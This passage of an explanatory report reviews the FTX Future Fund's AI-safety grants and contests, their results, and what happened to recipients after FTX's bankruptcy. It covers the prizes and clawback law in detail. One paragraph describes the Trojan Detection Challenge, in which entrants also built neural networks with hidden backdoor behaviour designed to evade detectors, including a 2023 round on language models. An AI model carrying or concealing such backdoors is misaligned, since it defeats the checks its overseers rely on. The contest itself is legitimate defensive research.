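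The models in the contest are long obsolete, and its results are now mainly of historical and methodological interest. Researchers have since looked for inverse scaling elsewhere. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) builds on the prize's datasets and presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in several standard benchmarks. The effect on those problems was large, partly because the researchers measured it on the problems where larger models had done worse. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey of the field, still uses Hindsight Neglect to explain inverse scaling, although GPT-4 solved that task more than three years earlier.

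### Who paid the winners?

The second round closed on 27 October 2022, about two weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the organizers had to pay most of the winners after their funder collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $49,500 grant for the prize to FAR AI, an AI safety research organization that handled the prize money. In their paper, McKenzie and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the prize and don't mention the Future Fund.

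Open Philanthropy's grant therefore probably covered most or all of the prizes. The sums don't quite match, since 11 prizes of $5,000 come to $55,000. But the organizers said they would pay only winners "eligible for prize money", and one winner is listed as working at FAR AI, so the total owed may have been lower. No public record shows how much each winner received, or whether any of the Future Fund's $250,000 arrived before the collapse.

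The loss of the money was probably not why the organizers withheld the larger prizes, because they had also awarded only third prizes in the first round, which they decided while the Future Fund was still operating. The contest needed only about a fifth of its advertised prize pool, so it was cheap to rescue.

### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by about 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was close to the result of the 2016 survey. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

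The low response rate may have biased the results, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Respondents' forecasts also changed considerably with the wording of the questions. The survey is probably better evidence that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers than it is about when any particular machine would be built.

AI Impacts replaced the 2022 survey with a new one in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results, which drew on 2,778 researchers from six venues. Their combined forecast for the same milestone was 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from a little over a year before. The 2022 survey made that shift visible, since the nearest comparison would otherwise have been from 2016. This may be the most useful thing the $250,000 grant paid for, although it is unclear how much of the money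 went to the survey.

### The other contests

The 2022 MineRL BASALT contest, which received $155,000, set four tasks in Minecraft that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically. They included finding a cave, making a waterfall and building a house in the style of a village. Entrants started from a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing the game, and could improve it with human demonstrations or feedback. Human judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt. The contest gave researchers a way to compare methods for teaching vague goals, but the winning systems, though better than simple baselines, were still far worse than human players. General-purpose AI agents have advanced a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

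In the Trojan Detection Challenge, which offered $50,000 in prizes, entrants could try to detect hidden behavior in neural networks, work out what would trigger it, or build networks with hidden behavior that detectors would miss. Including attacks was sensible, because a detector that works only on crude examples could give developers false confidence. The organizers ran another edition in 2023 on large language models, by then a more relevant target than the image classifiers that dominated earlier work.

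It is unclear which papers won the $30,000 in robustness prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference. The fund wanted the judges to favor papers relevant to long-term threats. Because a best-paper prize mostly rewards completed work, it would have to influence research mainly by encouraging people to choose such topics.

The two contests for public materials on AI risk received $40,000, and there is also no clear evidence of their effect. Good explanations could have reached many people at little cost, but judging the contests' effect would require knowing which entries won, who used them and whether they changed anyone's mind.

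### Theory, risk modeling and policy

The three grants for theory and risk modeling came to $852,000. ALTER's $200,000 for a mathematician works out to about $67,000 to $133,000 a year, depending on how long the post lasted. The mathematician's name isn't on the public list, and no paper or theorem can be credited to the grant with confidence. Foundational mathematics can take many years to prove useful, so a lack of visible applications by 2026 would mean little. The lack of identifiable papers is a bigger problem, since such a post normally produces them.

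The $272,000 grant for Modeling Transformative AI Risks should be easier to judge because it had a concrete goal. The researchers had already mapped how different assumptions about AI lead to different risks, but no finished quantitative model can be tied to the grant. The project may have stopped when the funding did, or it may have produced only partial or private work.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who received $380,000, was already a prominent voice on AI risk in Sweden and has continued to write and speak about it. The grant's effect is hard to assess because there is no public breakdown of what it added to the work he would have done anyway.

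The largest grant without a traceable result is the $1 million (about $333,000 a year) for the Federation of American Scientists' work on immigration and AI policy. The fund didn't name the researcher or the assistant. It also didn't set a public target, such as a number of reports or a particular change in the law. Even if the work influenced immigration policy, its effect on AI safety would be uncertain. Making it easier for skilled researchers to move to the United States could bring in people who work on safety or advise the government, but it could also speed up AI development there.

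Everett Smith's $35,000 grant paid for a retreat on AI governance. There appears to be no public record of who attended or what they decided. Policy retreats are often private, and their main benefit may be the relationships attendees form, so this one could have been worthwhile without producing anything public.

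## What happened to these grants when FTX failed?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund stopped paying out. Some recipients never got money the fund had promised them, and others worried that they would have to repay money they had already spent. There appears to be no public case in which the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies and their administrators) sued over an AI regrant before the main deadline for doing so passed in November 2024. The collapse also ended the fund's plan to find out how well regranting had worked.

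### Unpaid grants

According to Fortune (2022), the fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. "We are now unable to perform our work or process grants," Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement. They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its commitments.

There is no public figure for how much the fund left unpaid, or how much of that was for AI regrants. The fund had probably paid the small student grants in full, since they were for work in the summer of 2022. Grants for several years of work, such as the three-year one to the Federation of American Scientists, were at greater risk of going unpaid.

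The best-documented loss is Korbinian Kettnaker's. Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that the fund had promised Kettnaker $158,000 and had paid none of it by November. Kettnaker's college set a deadline of 31 January to find other funding. Kettnaker found none, put the PhD on hold and left the next day. Kettnaker had applied for the grant, which suggests that it came through the open call rather than a regrant, and it is unclear whether the research concerned AI safety.

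Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, across all the fund's routes and causes. One student believed that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That seems high, because by mid-June the fund had made only 119 grants of any kind under $50,000. But it may have made many more over the summer, and some students received money through programs it supported.

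### How clawbacks work

A failing company often pays some people shortly before it collapses and leaves others with nothing. A clawback lets the bankruptcy estate recover those payments and share the money among all creditors. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* provides two main ways to do this.

The easier way for the estate to recover a payment applies to the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that began in mid-August 2022, and doesn't require proof of fraud. The U.S. Code does require that the payment went to a creditor, for a debt the company already owed, while the company was insolvent, though news reports tended to mention only the 90 days. An outright gift fits this rule poorly because it doesn't settle a debt, but an installment due under a signed grant agreement fits better.

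The harder route covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, which includes every grant the Future Fund made. The estate can try to show either that the company made the payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in serious financial trouble, such as insolvency. In either case, the recipient need not have done anything wrong.

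A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that they gave FTX value for it. But the U.S. Code defines value as property or the settling of a debt. Alignment research published for anyone to read gave FTX neither, so a grantee who did all the promised work might still have had no defense. The law also protects some gifts to charities from claims that don't allege intent to defraud, but only if "a natural person" made the gift, so a donation from an FTX company would not qualify.

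How easily the bankruptcy estate could recover a grant also depended on which entity had sent it. The FTX Foundation's nonprofit corporation did not file for bankruptcy, but some grants had come from Alameda Research, which did. Grants from the foundation were harder to recover, though an estate can sometimes pursue money that passed through an intermediary.

The U.S. Code generally gives a bankruptcy estate two years from the start of the case to sue, which for FTX meant until November 2024. This deadline is separate from the two-year period for past payments. The estate apparently didn't get an extension, according to the EA Forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline, but the estate could still pursue people it had already sued and people who had signed an agreement to extend it. A grantee in New Zealand commented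 that a six-year limit might apply there, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a small grant.

People whom the fund still owed money could try to claim against the estate as creditors if they had a binding agreement, though nobody knew at first whether anything would be left for them.

### The documented cases

Only two of the documented cases are clearly regrants, and neither is known to have concerned AI.

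| Recipient | Amount | Regrant? | AI safety? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance researcher | $33,000 | Yes | No | Spent about 80% and tried to return the rest |
| Recipient of a travel grant | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Received it after 11 August 2022 and asked publicly about having to repay it |
| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Never received the money |
| Anonymous US student | Over $150,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Was trying to return it in April 2023 |
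| Anonymous EA Forum commenter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Gave the full amount to other charities after the deadline |
| Alignment Research Center | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Returned the grant in 2024, less expenses |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Mostly not | Yes | The estate looked into the payments |

In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. The request didn't mention the Future Fund. Two months later Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to "sit tight". That was reasonable for someone with a small grant, since a lawsuit could easily have cost the estate more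 than it recovered.

The two AI organizations were in a different position from most regrantees. In *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, called its decision to return the money "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of its grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC acknowledged that the decision would be harder for an organization that had already spent its grant. ARC's grant is not among the 21 AI entries on the July 2022 regrants list.

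The Center for AI Safety is a partial exception, because it ran ML Safety Scholars with a regrant of up to $490,000. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reports that the estate was looking into payments totaling about 13 times that amount. The regrant may have been among them, but it can't have been the main reason for the inquiry.

No one with an AI regrant seems to have said publicly whether they kept or returned the money. This may be because most of them had small grants and had finished the work. They were also wary of discussing their finances on a forum that the estate's lawyers could read.

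### The case for giving up unspent money

The fullest account is by the freelance researcher in the table, who received regrants to find and train research analysts. By November 2022 she had spent about four-fifths of the money on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out. She kept the rest until the legal deadline had passed, then decided it wasn't hers.

She argues that modern prosperity depends on people being able to trust one another with money, and that a norm allowing theft for a good enough cause would destroy that trust. The usual remedy is to stop thieves from keeping what they stole. Since FTX's executives stole partly to fund projects they cared about, she thinks the equivalent is to stop spending the money on those projects. Her regrantor had allowed her to spend the remainder on anything reasonable, but FTX would still have indirectly agreed to support whatever project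 she chose.

She doesn't apply this to money people had already earned or committed. She counts taxes on the grant as spent, along with the costs to someone who moved countries for a grant and then had to move home. She also doesn't think people should ruin their lives to repay what is left.

She emailed the estate for months and got no answer. Her fallback was to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, which she chose because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty. That does nothing for FTX's customers. The estate expected to repay them about 120% of their claims, but it valued their cryptocurrency at the low prices of November 2022, and bitcoin had since risen about sixfold. Giving the money to an unrelated charity only keeps it from serving FTX's goals, and $6,000 or so is unlikely to deter a future fraud. The argument is more convincing as a rule for everyone with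 unspent money than as a reason for this one donation.

One reader agreed but wanted to treat individuals much more leniently than charities. A worker who accepts a grant gives up time they could have sold to someone else. A cancer charity that receives $500,000 and spends it on cancer research has lost nothing comparable, because it exists to fund that research. At worst, it has paid for some projects it would otherwise have rejected.

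On this view, people like Thomas Kwa and David Xu, whose regrants paid for a few months of their time, would owe little or nothing once they had done the work. Ought, which received $5 million, would have a weaker excuse for not repaying. But a charity that has spent a grant can repay it only by using other donors' money or cutting current work, and that burden falls on people who had no part in accepting the grant. Whether the money is still unspent therefore seems a better test of what a recipient owes than whether the recipient is a person or an organization.

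### Replacement funding

Open Philanthropy made the main offer of help. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or effective altruism community building. Grantees could apply even if they had enough money to continue for some time, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors.

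Open Philanthropy judged applications by the same standard as its other grants for the long-term future, and it expected that standard to rise. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications, though it would give some weight to stability and continuity. A regrant had needed only one enthusiastic regrantor and a quick check for problems, so the unusual projects that regranting was meant to find were probably among the least likely to qualify.

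The application was easy. A commenter called Vael, presumably Vael Gates of the AI Safety Field Building Hub, reported that the instructions on the form were to attach old proposals and not to write anything new.

Open Philanthropy decided not to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader had suggested that insurance might be cheap and would spare people a lot of stress. Another pointed out that it could attract lawsuits, since an estate has little reason to sue a student with no savings but more reason to sue one with a wealthy backer.

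Open Philanthropy had also paused most of its new grants for the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* says the organization would ask many applicants to wait about a month, but would still make urgent grants that clearly met its standard. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published under the organization's current name, Coefficient Giving, lists the program for FTX grantees among its 2022 work. It is unclear how much went to people with AI regrants, although the Inverse Scaling Prize received replacement money.

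Other offers were much smaller or slower. On 13 November, Nonlinear, an AI safety organization, announced emergency grants of less than $10,000, with an application form that took under ten minutes. An AI safety microgrant round offered grants of up to $2,000 from a pot of $6,000, which would have covered about two weeks of Kwa's regrant. A fellowship for PhD students working on existential risk from AI offered several years of support, but its deadline was 15 November, four days after the bankruptcy. The US National Science Foundation had $20 million for AI safety research, with a first deadline in May 2023.

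### The review that never came

In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund called regranting the model it was "currently most excited about". It thought it would have missed most of the projects without regrantors, and it judged the projects about as good as its other grants. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

The fund estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants by value anyway. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the figure depends mostly on a few large grants, and the people who made the estimate had approved the grants themselves only months earlier, when few projects had produced results. The estimate also suggests that regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and less for seeing merit that the staff would have missed.

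The fund didn't say why many regrantors had made no grants. It planned to continue the trial until October and then review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. It was also developing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. The fund appears not to have published a review in the few weeks between the end of the trial and the collapse.

The fund had unusually good material for one. It had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, so it could have compared the two groups' choices without worrying as much that better-connected people had ended up with the budgets. A reader of the June update suggested other methods:

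- compare projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it
- use chance differences between regrantors, as economists do when courts assign cases to judges at random
- approve some borderline grants by lottery

All of these would have required the fund to check a few years later what had happened to the projects, including those it rejected. Even then, comparing people with and without budgets would not have shown whether regranting was better than ordinary grantmaking, and the samples would have been small because so many regrantors were inactive. Outsiders can't do the analysis now because the fund never published the regrantors' names or which group each person was in.

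Manifund still runs a public regranting program, and most of its recent grants concern AI. By mid-2026 its 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant is about $15,000, compared with about $185,000 at the Future Fund. Manifund's regrantors gave $2.0 million in the cycle that began in spring 2025. The largest recipient was Forethought, a group studying how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, which received $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, Neel Nanda, wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Another regrantor, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone at the time. Apart Research received $115,000 from four regrantors. It had received $95,000 through the Future Fund's program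 in 2022 and was about to run out of money in June 2025.
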